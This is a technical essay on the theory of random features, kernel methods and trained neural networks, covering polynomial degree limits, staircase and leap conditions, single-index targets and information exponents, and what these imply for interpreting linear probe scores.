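| 1 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 5,049 | none |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.0012 |

Such a layer, with 5,120 features, has nearly as many features as there are quadratic functions, but only about 1/33 as many as there are cubic ones. It still may not fit quadratics well, because 5,120 features cannot reproduce all 5,150 constant, linear and quadratic functions, and part of each feature's variation goes into higher degrees. A purely cubic label is a much clearer case. If inputs were spread evenly over the sphere and a linear probe on 5,120 activations reached an R² of 0.5 on such a label, those activations would be very unlikely to be random features.

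Ghorbani and colleagues tested the prediction in simulations with 20 to 100 inputs. The target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half, and random features did no better on it than a constant prediction. Hidden units can do better on such functions when their weights suit the target. For the cubic target Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ), with 30 or 50 inputs, they pointed each weight vector along a single coordinate axis and fitted only the readout. The error fell well below that of the constant prediction. They chose these weights knowing the target, so the result concerns what a network can represent, not what training finds.

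A lazy network has more features per hidden unit than a random-feature model, so it can fit polynomials one degree higher at the same width. In the simulations, the features from the internal weights fitted the quadratic target but not the cubic one. The advantage disappears when both models have the same number of features. With 100 inputs, 5,120 hidden units give 512,000 features from the internal weights, about three times the number of cubic terms. A network of that width might therefore fit a cubic target in the lazy regime, without learning new features.

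### The activation function

Width is not enough if the activation function σ, the nonlinear function in each unit, lacks the required degree. For instance, if σ is a quadratic polynomial, every readout is at most quadratic at any width.

The ReLU has a less obvious gap. It satisfies

ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2,

a linear function plus one that does not change when u changes sign. Without offsets, any weighted sum of ReLU units is therefore a linear function of x plus an even one. A purely cubic function is odd and uncorrelated with every linear function, so its R² is exactly 0 at any width. The same is true of degrees 5, 7 and so on. Training the internal weights does not help, because the identity holds for all weights. A failure of this kind reveals a limit of the architecture and has no bearing on feature learning.

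Adding an offset to the ReLU removes the gap. Ghorbani and colleagues used ReLU(u − 0.5) in their simulations and note that almost any nonzero offset behaves similarly. In high dimensions, a unit's input w·x is close to a standard Gaussian variable G. The strength of degree k in the unit's output is then the average of σ(G) times the k-th Hermite polynomial, which is G² − 1 for k = 2 and G³ − 3G for k = 3. For ReLU(u − b), this average is bφ(b) at degree 3 and (b² − 1)φ(b) at degree 4, where φ is the Gaussian density. The cubic part vanishes only at b = 0, and the quartic part only at b = 1 or −1. An untrained baseline for an odd label should therefore include offsets, because a network that starts with all its offsets at zero can make the label look harder for random features than it is.

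### The limit on sample size

The width limit assumes unlimited examples. Ghorbani and colleagues prove a separate limit for kernel methods, which have unlimited features but only n training examples. This limit applies to every kernel whose value depends only on the inner product of its two inputs. If n is smaller than dᵏ⁺¹ by a factor of at least a small power of d, no such method captures any appreciable part of the target above degree k. Kernel ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, attains the limit once n is well above dᵏ log d, if the kernel contains all degrees up to k.

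The two proofs are closely related. For these kernels, the similarity between a new input x and a training input xᵢ is a fixed nonlinear function of x·xᵢ, so it has the same form as a random feature with weight vector xᵢ. Since the training inputs also point in random directions, the theorem about N features becomes a theorem about n examples.

The sample limit also applies to fully connected networks of any depth with the usual Gaussian starting weights, because they have a kernel of this type in the lazy regime. In that regime, a network needs nearly d³ examples to do better than a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁, a function of a single coordinate. Tuning the penalty does not change this. Every penalty below a certain threshold gives the same error in the limit, including one so small that the method fits its training examples almost perfectly.

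A real probe has finitely many features and examples. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that the smaller of the two numbers sets the highest polynomial degree the probe can fit. The counting ceiling is consistent with this for a probe with a penalty on its squared weights. With 100 inputs, 5,120 random features and 2,000 labelled examples, the expected R² on a purely quadratic label is at most 2,000/5,049, or about 0.4. A low untrained baseline can therefore result from too few examples, and collecting more might raise it considerably.

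### When inputs vary along a few directions

Real data seldom spread evenly in all directions, and kernel methods do well on some image datasets despite the thousands of pixels. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this with a model in which the input has d₀ signal directions and d − d₀ noise directions. The variance along each signal direction is r² times the variance along each noise direction, and the target depends only on the signal. Both limits then hold with d replaced by an effective dimension,

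max(d₀, d/r²).

The formula reflects how much a random unit responds to one signal direction. A random weighted sum of the inputs has total variance proportional to r²d₀ + d − d₀, of which each signal direction contributes r². This is about 1/d₀ of the variance if the signal dominates. If the noise dominates, it is about r²/d, so the unit responds to each signal direction as it would to one of d/r² equally strong inputs.

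Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations used 1,024 inputs with 16 signal directions. The table applies the formula to that setting.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

Representing cubic functions of the signal takes on the order of a few thousand random features when the ratio is 64, compared with around a billion when it is 1. A strong signal does not make a label easier to represent if the label depends on other directions, in which the input barely varies.

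In the simulations, the target was a fourth-degree polynomial of the signal with no linear part, and the training set had about a million examples. Larger variance ratios sharply reduced the error of random features and lazy models. Rescaling the number of features by the effective dimension made the curves for different ratios nearly coincide, as the theory predicts. As the number of examples grew, kernel regression showed the same pattern. Fully trained two-layer networks had lower errors and were much less sensitive to the ratio. Their test error still rose somewhat as the ratio fell. The theory does not explain this rise, because its result for trained networks covers only what they can represent.

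Two experiments on images tested whether the same mechanism operates in real data. In a photograph, most of the variation and class information lies in the low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark. The first experiment added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each. This noise makes the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. On the original images, random features, lazy models, kernels and a trained two-layer network had similar accuracies. As the noise increased, the accuracy of all the fixed-feature methods fell quickly, while the trained network's accuracy fell less and ended well above theirs.

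The other experiment kept the high frequencies and replaced the low ones with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, so the directions of greatest variance no longer held information about the class. Kernels again lost accuracy much faster than the corresponding trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiments did not measure the degree of the labels or the effective dimension of the images. Trained networks might also tolerate such noise for other reasons.

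For a probe, the number of activations or pixels is therefore a poor guide to which polynomial degrees random features can efficiently represent. A maximum degree estimated from this raw dimension can be far too low, so it is safer to test an untrained baseline on the actual data.

### Staircases

Degree governs what fixed features can do, but it is a poor predictor of what training can do. Consider two functions of d fair bits:

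x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions have degree 3 and depend on the same three bits. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) prove that any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ features and d³ examples to fit either function accurately for every choice of the three bits. Gradient descent can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to d, but it needs more to learn the product alone.

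The difference comes from the order in which a hidden unit's weights grow. Suppose the unit has a smooth activation function σ and its weights start near 0. Early in training, the weight on bit i grows at a rate proportional to the average of

f(x) · xᵢ · σ′(w·x),

where f is the target. While all the weights are near 0, the factor σ′(w·x) is nearly constant, so the rate is proportional to the average of f(x)xᵢ. For the sum, this average is 1 for the first bit and 0 for all the others, and only w₁ grows. Once w₁ is nonzero, σ′(w·x) contains a term proportional to w₁x₁. The average of f(x)x₁x₂ is also 1, so w₂ begins to grow at a rate proportional to w₁. The next term in the expansion of σ′ contains w₁w₂x₁x₂, and through it the product x₁x₂x₃ makes w₃ grow.

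With every constant set to 1, the early growth is

w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2, w₃ = t⁴/8.

For the product x₁x₂x₃ alone, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ grow at rates w₂w₃, w₁w₃ and w₁w₂. If they all start at exactly 0, none of them ever moves. Random starting weights have a size of about 1/√d, so each rate begins at about 1/d, and training spends a long time on a plateau. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, w₁ grows, but training then gets stuck because w₂ and w₃ can each grow only once the other has.

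Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition on the target, written as a sum of parities with nonzero coefficients. The target has the merged-staircase property if its parities can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that has not appeared in an earlier one. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, because the four single bits can come first and the last term then adds no new bit. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ introduces two new bits at once.

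A two-layer network whose internal weights move substantially during training can learn a target with a fixed number of relevant bits from order d examples only if the target has this property. Otherwise, the error stays above a positive constant. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of the target's coefficients. The exceptions that Abbe and colleagues describe have symmetries. For example, swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged. In the large-d limit, every hidden unit then keeps equal weights on bits 1 and 2, so the network's coefficients on x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are always equal, while the target's are 1 and 0.

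Random features can also predict a staircase better than its cubic term alone, because two of its three equal-variance terms have degree 1 or 2. With 100 fair bits, there are 161,700 three-bit parities. For 5,120 random features with sign-symmetric weights, the expected R² is at most about 0.03 for the cubic term alone and about 0.68 for the staircase. A probe with an R² of 0.6 on the staircase may therefore not have recovered any of the cubic term. Testing each term separately would show whether it had.

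### Leap

Targets with the merged-staircase property need order d examples, and the leap measures how much harder other targets are. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap as the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds when the target's terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A target with the merged-staircase property has leap 1, and a single parity of k bits has leap k. The terms of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ add one, two and four new coordinates, so its leap is 4 although its degree is 6.

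For Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate counts toward the leap as many times as its power, so x₁² − 1 has leap 2. Adding a degree-11 term in coordinates already learned from simpler terms does not raise the leap. As with sparse parities, the hard part is finding the relevant coordinates.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network trained on one fresh example per step needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

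steps, up to logarithmic factors, except for special choices of coefficients. The number of examples is the same. The total computing time has one more factor of d, because every step updates d weights in each hidden unit. The table compares three targets of degree 6, with figures for d = 100 that ignore constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Examples, kernel methods | Examples, gradient descent |
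|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d⁵ = 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d² = 10⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d = 10² |

Training the internal weights reduces the number of examples needed to learn an isolated product by only one factor of d. It reduces the required width far more, as the theorems on sparse parity show. Much larger reductions in examples require intermediate terms. A network that represents a high-degree label after moderate training has therefore probably learned something easier first, either from the target or from the distribution of its inputs.

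The proofs cover part of the conjecture, for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and Gaussian inputs. The internal weights are trained before the readout, with an extra step that keeps the weights bounded. For targets with several terms, the proofs show that the internal weights learn the relevant coordinates in sequence, mainly when the terms are nested and each adds at least two to the degree. Abbe and colleagues prove that the whole procedure reaches a small error for two kinds of single term, a product of distinct coordinates and a Hermite polynomial of one coordinate. If training of the internal weights stops early by a factor logarithmic in d, no readout can recover the label from a narrow network, and the best R² is at most log(d)/dᵏ for a term of degree k.

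Matching lower bounds exist for statistical query methods that use only correlations with the label. On bits, these methods need on the order of d^leap queries, but for Gaussian inputs the proven exponent is only half the leap. Reusing examples might reduce the number needed, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^max(leap/2, 1) examples would then be enough.

In one experiment, a network of 300 hidden units, with both layers trained in the ordinary way, learned a function of 100 bits with four terms: the first bit, and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The leaps between them are 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus, at roughly d steps for the first term, d³ for each of the next two and d⁴ for the last. There are about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ parities of 14 bits among 100, so fixed features cannot realistically fit the last term for an arbitrary choice of bits.

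### The same rule for examples in a prompt

The dᵏ rule also appears when a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, with its weights fixed. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two small models built on linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to combine information across a prompt. Each task has its own hidden direction, and the label is a fixed nonlinear function of the input's projection onto that direction. One model, the kernel learner, turns every input into fixed polynomial features before applying attention. The other, the feature learner, applies attention to the raw inputs and then applies a trained nonlinear function to the single number that attention outputs.

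For unlimited pretraining on many different tasks, Gu and colleagues prove how the error depends on the number L of examples in the prompt. Let cₖ² be the share of the label's variance at degree k. If the prompts have the same length in training and in use, their formula for the kernel learner simplifies, and the fraction of the degree-k part that it misses is

B(d, k) / (B(d, k) + cₖ²L).

The kernel learner therefore recovers the linear part with about d examples, the quadratic part with about d², and so on. The feature learner starts to recover all degrees together, in a single transition at about d examples. Attention estimates the hidden direction from the linear part of the label, and the trained function then supplies the higher degrees. The theorem requires the target to have a nonzero linear part, and therefore a leap of 1.

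In the test case used by Gu and colleagues, the linear part has three quarters of the variance and the quadratic part has one quarter. With 16 inputs and 256 examples in the prompt, their formulas give an error of 0.23 for the kernel learner and 0.09 for the feature learner, relative to a label variance of 1. Experiments with 16 inputs agreed closely with the formulas. The kernel learner's features are a complete set of polynomials of the chosen degrees. They left random features to future work, so the result is an example of the rule for fixed features in general.

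In one setting, the kernel learner did better than the feature learner on the tasks used in pretraining. With 32 inputs, only 24 different pretraining tasks and 1.2 million training prompts, its error on those tasks was 0.037, compared with 0.046 for the feature learner. On new tasks, its error was 0.657, compared with 0.354. The kernel learner has far more trainable weights in its attention layer, which let it fit the 24 directions in the pretraining tasks.

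## A single neuron and other single-index targets

A single-index target depends on the input x only through its projection on one hidden direction. The simplest nonlinear example is a single ReLU neuron. A well-known theorem proves that random features cannot efficiently approximate it, but only when the approximation must be extremely precise. On Gaussian inputs, a linear function of x explains 73 percent of the variance of a ReLU neuron without an offset. For a single-index label to be hard to read out from random features, most of its variance must come from high-degree components. Trained networks can often learn such labels once they have found the hidden direction.

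### A neuron that random features cannot approximate

Yehudai and Shamir consider the target ReLU(w\*·x + b\*), where the input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The predictor is a weighted sum of r features, Σ uᵢfᵢ(x). The features can be almost any functions, including the outputs of a deep network with random weights, as long as their size is not exponential in d.

In the formal theorem, the weight vector w\* has length d³, although the paper's introduction gives d². For large enough d, there is an offset b\* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 with the following property. If the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then with high probability over the random features

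r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest readout weight must therefore grow exponentially with d. The result holds for every direction of w\* if the features start with a random linear map of the input, as in an ordinary network. For arbitrary features, it holds for at least one direction. Gradient descent can learn a single neuron on Gaussian inputs, although most proofs of this leave out the offset.

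The proof uses a triangle wave ψ, which zigzags between −1 and 1 with period 4. Each bend takes one ReLU, so about 6d² ReLUs produce the wave on the range from −6d² to 6d². For a vector v of norm d, the projection v·x has standard deviation d, so for large d, ψ(v·x) oscillates many times over the typical range of the inputs. Waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated, much as different parities are, so any fixed function has an exponentially small average squared correlation with the wave in a random direction.

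A sum of features with moderate weights is then also nearly uncorrelated with the wave, so it cannot approximate the wave, whose average square is at least 1/6. But apart from a constant, the wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons with weights of size at most 2. If the features could approximate each of these neurons closely enough, they could approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one. The neurons' errors can add up, so this argument only rules out approximating every neuron to within about 1/d². Multiplying each neuron by d² raises this error threshold to a constant and the length of the neuron's weight vector from d to d³.

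Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the readout weights was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this with a version of the counting bound, so the number of features must be exponential regardless of the size of the readout weights.

### Steepness and oscillation

The long weight vector matters because it makes the target steep relative to the allowed error. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, work out how the necessary number of features depends on this steepness. Their inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. A target has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and ε is the allowed root-mean-square error. The number of random ReLU features needed to fit every such target is

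exp(c · min{(L²/ε²) log(2 + dε²/L²), d log(2 + L²/(dε²))}).

The upper and lower bounds both have this form, with different constants c. The lower bound places no limit on the readout weights. The upper bound uses a distribution of random weights that depends on L, ε and d but not on the particular target.

The number of features is polynomial in d when L/ε is fixed, as it is for a neuron with weights of length 1 and a fixed allowed error. Yehudai and Shamir's neuron has an L/ε of about 7d³, which would make the number of features exponential in d on the cube. Even a polynomial number can be far too large to be practical. For L/ε = 2, the width in the formal upper bound grows as d³⁴.

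Hsu and colleagues also give an explicit hard target, a multiple of

sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)).

This is a single-index function, because it depends only on the sum of the first ℓ coordinates. It also behaves like a parity in that its average over any one of these coordinates is 0, since the sine completes exactly one period as the coordinate runs from −1 to 1. So it is uncorrelated with every function that does not depend on all ℓ coordinates, and therefore with every polynomial of degree below ℓ.

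The functions for different choices of ℓ coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, so the same counting bound applies to them as to ℓ-bit parities. With 100 inputs and ℓ = 4, 1,000 random features have an expected R² of at most 0.00026. Unlike the theorem about a single neuron, this result implies a low probe score.

### How much of a neuron is easy to predict

Splitting a ReLU neuron's output into parts of different degree gives the score that a probe can reach on it. Suppose the neuron has no offset. Multiplying its weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so the length of the weight vector does not affect R². If that length is set to 1, the output is ReLU(G), where G is a standard Gaussian variable.

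The average of ReLU(G) is 1/√(2π) and its average square is 1/2, so its variance is

1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

The best linear predictor has slope E[G·ReLU(G)] = 1/2 and explains a variance of 1/4. Its R² is 0.25/0.341, or about 0.73. The quadratic part is a multiple of G² − 1, which has variance 2. Since E[(G² − 1)·ReLU(G)] = 1/√(2π), this part explains a further variance of

(1/(2π))/2 = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080.

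The linear and quadratic parts together reach an R² of about 0.97.

This is compatible with the theorem because an error of 1/50 is tiny compared with the neuron's variance. With weights of length d³ and an offset much smaller than d³, the variance is about 0.34d⁶. For d = 100, an error of 1/50 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the variance, which is too small a shortfall for any probe experiment to detect.

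A large negative offset makes a neuron harder to predict, because the neuron then responds to few inputs. The table gives the best R² that predictors of limited degree can achieve for ReLU(G − b).

| Offset b | Inputs with nonzero output | Degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

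The degree limits for high-dimensional inputs imply that random features can recover the linear part of a neuron's output when there are many more than d features, and the quadratic part when there are many more than d². A probe's R² of 0.7 on a typical neuron's output is therefore no evidence of feature learning. The same score would be more informative for a neuron that responds to 2 percent of inputs.

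### Removing the low-degree parts

A single-index label becomes hard for random features once its low-degree parts are gone. Take the cube of the projection, which splits into

G³ = (G³ − 3G) + 3G.

The two parts are uncorrelated and have variances of 6 and 9. A linear predictor therefore reaches an R² of 9/15 = 0.6 on the cube.

The remaining part, G³ − 3G, is the third Hermite polynomial. It is uncorrelated with G because E[G⁴] − 3E[G²] = 3 − 3 = 0, and with G² because it is an odd function. The other directions of x are independent of G, so including them doesn't improve the prediction. The best linear and quadratic predictors therefore have an R² of 0, and random features need on the order of d³ units, or about a million for 100 inputs.

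The subtraction works only if the projection is Gaussian. Suppose it is uniform with variance 1, so its average fourth power is 1.8. The covariance between the same label and the projection is then 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, and the label's variance is about 2.06. A linear predictor reaches an R² of 1.44/2.06, or about 0.70, on a label that was meant to have no linear part. Experimenters should therefore estimate the low-degree parts from their own data and subtract the estimates.

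### Finding the direction in one step

Once a network finds the hidden direction, only a function of one variable remains to be learned, and a modest number of ReLU units can fit it. How quickly gradient descent finds the direction depends on the label's information exponent, the lowest degree above 0 at which the label has a nonzero Hermite part. The exponent is 1 for a ReLU neuron, 2 for G² − 1 and 3 for G³ − 3G.

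When the exponent is 1, one gradient step is enough, because the average of the label times the input, E[y·x], is a multiple of the hidden direction and dominates the first gradient of every hidden unit. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) builds on an analysis by Jimmy Ba and colleagues (2022) of networks whose width and number of examples grow in proportion to d. After one large step, the weight matrix is approximately its random starting value plus a rank-one matrix. Each hidden unit's weight vector has moved by its own multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which correlates with the hidden direction.

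Lobo and colleagues prove that this step has nearly the same effect on the network's kernel as stretching the inputs. If k₀ is the kernel of the random starting features, the kernel after the step is approximately

k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½ x, Γ^½ x′), with Γ = A·I + B·uuᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and u is the hidden direction, written as a vector of length 1. The new features behave like random features of an input whose variance along u is A + B instead of A. For a step size proportional to d^ζ, with ζ at least 1/2 and below 1, A stays close to 1 and B grows as d^(2ζ−1). At ζ = 1/2, the extra variance stays constant as d grows. At ζ = 3/4, it grows as √d.

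Stretching the inputs makes functions of the hidden direction easier to fit, for the same reason that a strong signal direction lowers the effective dimension of real data. For ReLU units, Lobo and colleagues show that the stretch mainly strengthens the linear function along u. The stretch also mixes the kernel's leading component, which depends only on the length of x, with a quadratic function along u.

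*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), shows how one step can also find directions through the quadratic part of a label. The target is a polynomial of degree p in r hidden directions, and the inputs are Gaussian. The procedure first subtracts the labels' average and their linear part. For a ReLU unit with starting weights w, the first gradient then contains the average of

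y · x · 1[w·x > 0].

The last factor is a step function whose linear part is proportional to w·x, so the leading term of the gradient is proportional to Hw. Here H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. The target does not change in directions orthogonal to the hidden directions, so Hw always lies in the span of the hidden directions. As in Daniely and Malach's proof, weight decay cancels the starting weights. The procedure then draws new random offsets and trains the readout.

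This takes on the order of d²r + drᵖ examples, compared with dᵖ for kernel methods. For a fourth-degree polynomial that depends on one direction in a 100-dimensional input space, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The required width is of order rᵖ and does not depend on d. The proof requires H to have rank r, so that every hidden direction appears in the quadratic part. For a single-index target, the quadratic part must therefore be nonzero.

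Damian and colleagues also prove that the trained features transfer to other labels. After this first step, retraining only the readout is enough to learn any other polynomial of degree p in the same directions from about rᵖ new examples. If the network was trained on G² − 1, a linear probe could recover G³ − 3G from few examples, although the training label had no cubic part. The probe's success would show that the network had learned the hidden direction, but the cubic label would not have been useful for the training task.

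### Higher information exponents

Gerard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath introduced the term information exponent in a 2021 study of online gradient descent, which uses a fresh example at each step. A short calculation shows why training takes more steps as the exponent k increases. Let m be the cosine of the angle between a hidden unit's weight vector and the hidden direction. For random starting weights, m is about 1/√d.

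With step size η, and leaving out constants, the signal raises m by about

η·m^(k−1)

per step. Noise in the gradient spreads over all d directions and dilutes m by about η²dm. For growth to win at the start, η must be at most about d^(−k/2). If k is at least 3, the direction then takes about d^(k−1) steps to emerge. This agrees with the conjecture about the leap, since a Hermite polynomial of degree k has leap k. For G³ − 3G with 100 inputs, it means about 10,000 examples, compared with a million for kernel methods.

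Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for a family of single-index polynomials of degree p that violate their condition on H. The bound applies to methods that use only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. Treating the noise as ordinary sampling error, they infer that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples. They describe this step as heuristic because the proof lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas sampling errors are random.

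### Transforming labels and reusing data

Later work got around this limit by applying a nonlinear transformation to the label, which can make it correlated with the hidden projection even when the original label is not. In the earlier example, y = G³ − 3G, the label stays between −2 and 2 whenever G does. It therefore exceeds 2 only if G exceeds 2, and is below −2 only if G is below −2.

Define T(y) as 1 if y > 2, −1 if y < −2 and 0 otherwise. Only 4.6 percent of examples have a nonzero T(y), but the average of T(y)·G is 0.108, whereas the average of y·G is 0. The average of T(yᵢ)xᵢ over n examples therefore points towards the hidden direction, with an expected cosine of roughly

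1/√(1 + 3.9d/n).

With 100 inputs and 3,900 examples, the cosine is about 0.95. The method uses no neural network, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to d.

The generative exponent is the lowest positive information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. For G³ − 3G it is 1, although the information exponent is 3. It is 2 for typical even functions such as G², because G and −G give the same label, and transforming the label cannot separate them. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) notes that the exponent is at most 2 for generic targets, which include the common examples. In that case, efficient methods can find the direction from a number of examples proportional to d.

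Gradient descent can transform labels without being designed to do so, if it uses the same example more than once. A first step on the example (xᵢ, yᵢ) adds a multiple of yᵢxᵢ to a unit's weights. The squared length of xᵢ is about d, so with a step size of order 1/d the unit's input on that example shifts by an amount proportional to yᵢ. The second gradient then contains

yᵢ · σ′(w·xᵢ + c·yᵢ) · xᵢ,

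where c is a constant. This is a nonlinear function of the label times the input, and expanding σ′ generally gives a term in yᵢ³. For y = G³ − 3G, the average of y³·G is 324, so this term points along the hidden direction.

Montanari and Wang recount that in 2024 two groups, one including Luca Arnaboldi and Yatin Dandi and the other Jason Lee and Kazusato Oko, showed that networks which reuse data learn single-index polynomials from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier lower bound still holds for methods that use labels only by multiplying them by functions of the input, but gradient descent on repeated examples also uses labels in other ways. The information exponent is therefore a good guide to how many examples a network needs when training on fresh ones, but it can greatly overstate the number needed when training makes several passes over the data.

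### The threshold for a trained network

Montanari and Wang calculate the constant of proportionality between the number of examples n and the dimension d for two-layer networks whose first layer is trained by gradient descent on the full dataset. They let n and d grow while keeping the ratio n/d fixed.

The direction in a single-index target is called easy if some transformation of the label correlates with the projection, and hard otherwise. A target with several hidden directions can have both kinds. For example, if the label is a generic symmetric function of two projections, their sum is easy and their difference is hard, because swapping the projections flips the sign of the difference but leaves the label unchanged.

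Earlier work showed that a suitable network finds easy directions within a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang prove that its weights stay nearly orthogonal to the hard directions for any fixed number of steps, as n and d grow. Further progress depends on the curvature of the training loss. If the ratio n/d is above a certain threshold, and only then, the matrix of second derivatives develops a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with the hard directions. Moving along this eigenvector lowers the loss and brings the weights closer to those directions.

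The change in the second derivatives is proven, but its link to what training does after a number of steps that grows with log d rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

The main test case is a single neuron learning y = G², a problem known as phase retrieval. The best known efficient algorithm finds the direction once the ratio of examples to inputs, n/d, exceeds 0.5, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better. For gradient descent from random starting weights, the predicted threshold is about 6.0. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs, each repeated 60 times, agreed well with this prediction. With 1,000 inputs, the two thresholds are 500 and about 6,000 examples. Starting the neuron from a good estimate of the direction reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about five.

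The theory also accounts for a form of grokking. In a run with 5,000 inputs and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell while the test loss barely changed and the neuron remained misaligned with the hidden direction. Later the neuron aligned, and the gap between training and test loss disappeared. The delay gets longer as n/d approaches the threshold from above.

### Recovering the direction from a fixed kernel

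A kernel method can reveal the hidden direction too, even while its own predictions are poor. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple procedure for this. It fits kernel ridge regression to the data and computes the gradient of the fitted function f̂ at each training input. It then averages the outer products of these gradients,

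M = (1/n) Σ ∇f̂(xᵢ) ∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ,

and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as estimates of the hidden directions.

For a single-index target h(u·x), the gradient at every input is h′(u·x)·u, so the outer product of each gradient with itself is a nonnegative multiple of uuᵀ. These outer products do not cancel when averaged. Averaging the gradients themselves would fail for a target such as (u·x)² − 1, whose gradients 2(u·x)·u cancel out.

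With n = d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel regression approximately learns the part of the target up to degree p and misses the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that M still recovers the hidden directions if this low-degree part depends on all of them. Their theorem covers inputs whose coordinates are independent fair bits and hidden directions that are not too concentrated on a few of those coordinates.

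One of their test targets is

h(z) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24,

where z is the projection. For Gaussian z, the linear and fourth-degree parts each have variance 1. With somewhat more than d examples, a kernel method learns only the linear part, so its R² is about 0.5, but the gradient of that part already points in the right direction. In experiments with 100 inputs, the angle between the estimated and true directions became small as the number of examples grew, while the prediction error remained relatively large.

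Recursive Feature Machines, an existing family of kernel methods, use M to rescale the inputs and then refit the kernel. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first rescaling stretches the hidden directions and leaves the others almost unchanged relative to one another. Lobo and colleagues found a similar stretch after one gradient step in a neural network. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that the second fit then learns higher-degree parts. In their experiments, though, five rounds of refitting substantially reduced both the prediction error and the angle.

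A low score for a linear readout on fixed features therefore doesn't mean that the direction is hard to find from the data. For the test target above, someone with the inputs and labels could estimate the direction from the kernel's gradients, project the inputs onto it and fit the label in one dimension, without a trained network. This procedure has no advantage on G³ − 3G, whose lowest-degree part is cubic, unless the labels are transformed first. With the threshold transformation T(y), even a plain average finds the direction. An unusually flexible probe, trained on enough labels, might also find the direction. The degree limits apply to a probe only if it is a linear readout fitted to the original label.

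## Disjunctions of conjunctions

The theorems on parities, polynomials and single-index targets all assume a particular input distribution, such as fair bits or Gaussian coordinates, so the gap between trained networks and fixed features might depend on that choice. In 2026, two papers proved that the gap can persist when a learner must succeed on every input distribution. Their labels are disjunctions of conjunctions, meaning an OR of several ANDs. But the proofs concern exact representation, which is a much stricter requirement than a good probe score.

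### Learning under every input distribution

A typical separation uses the input distribution twice. The counting bound relies on different parities being uncorrelated, which is true of fair bits but not of inputs in general. The proof that training succeeds uses the same distribution to work out which weights the gradient will change. Changing the distribution can undermine either argument, and it can make a parity much easier to predict, as Daniely and Malach show with altered inputs. In *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, Srebro suggests that every function may be easy to learn on a suitable input distribution.

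In distribution-free learning, the designer fixes the network and its training settings in advance, and training must reach a small error for every target in a class, whatever the input distribution. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, an open problem for the learning theory conference COLT, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether a linear model can learn anything that a network learns in this sense.

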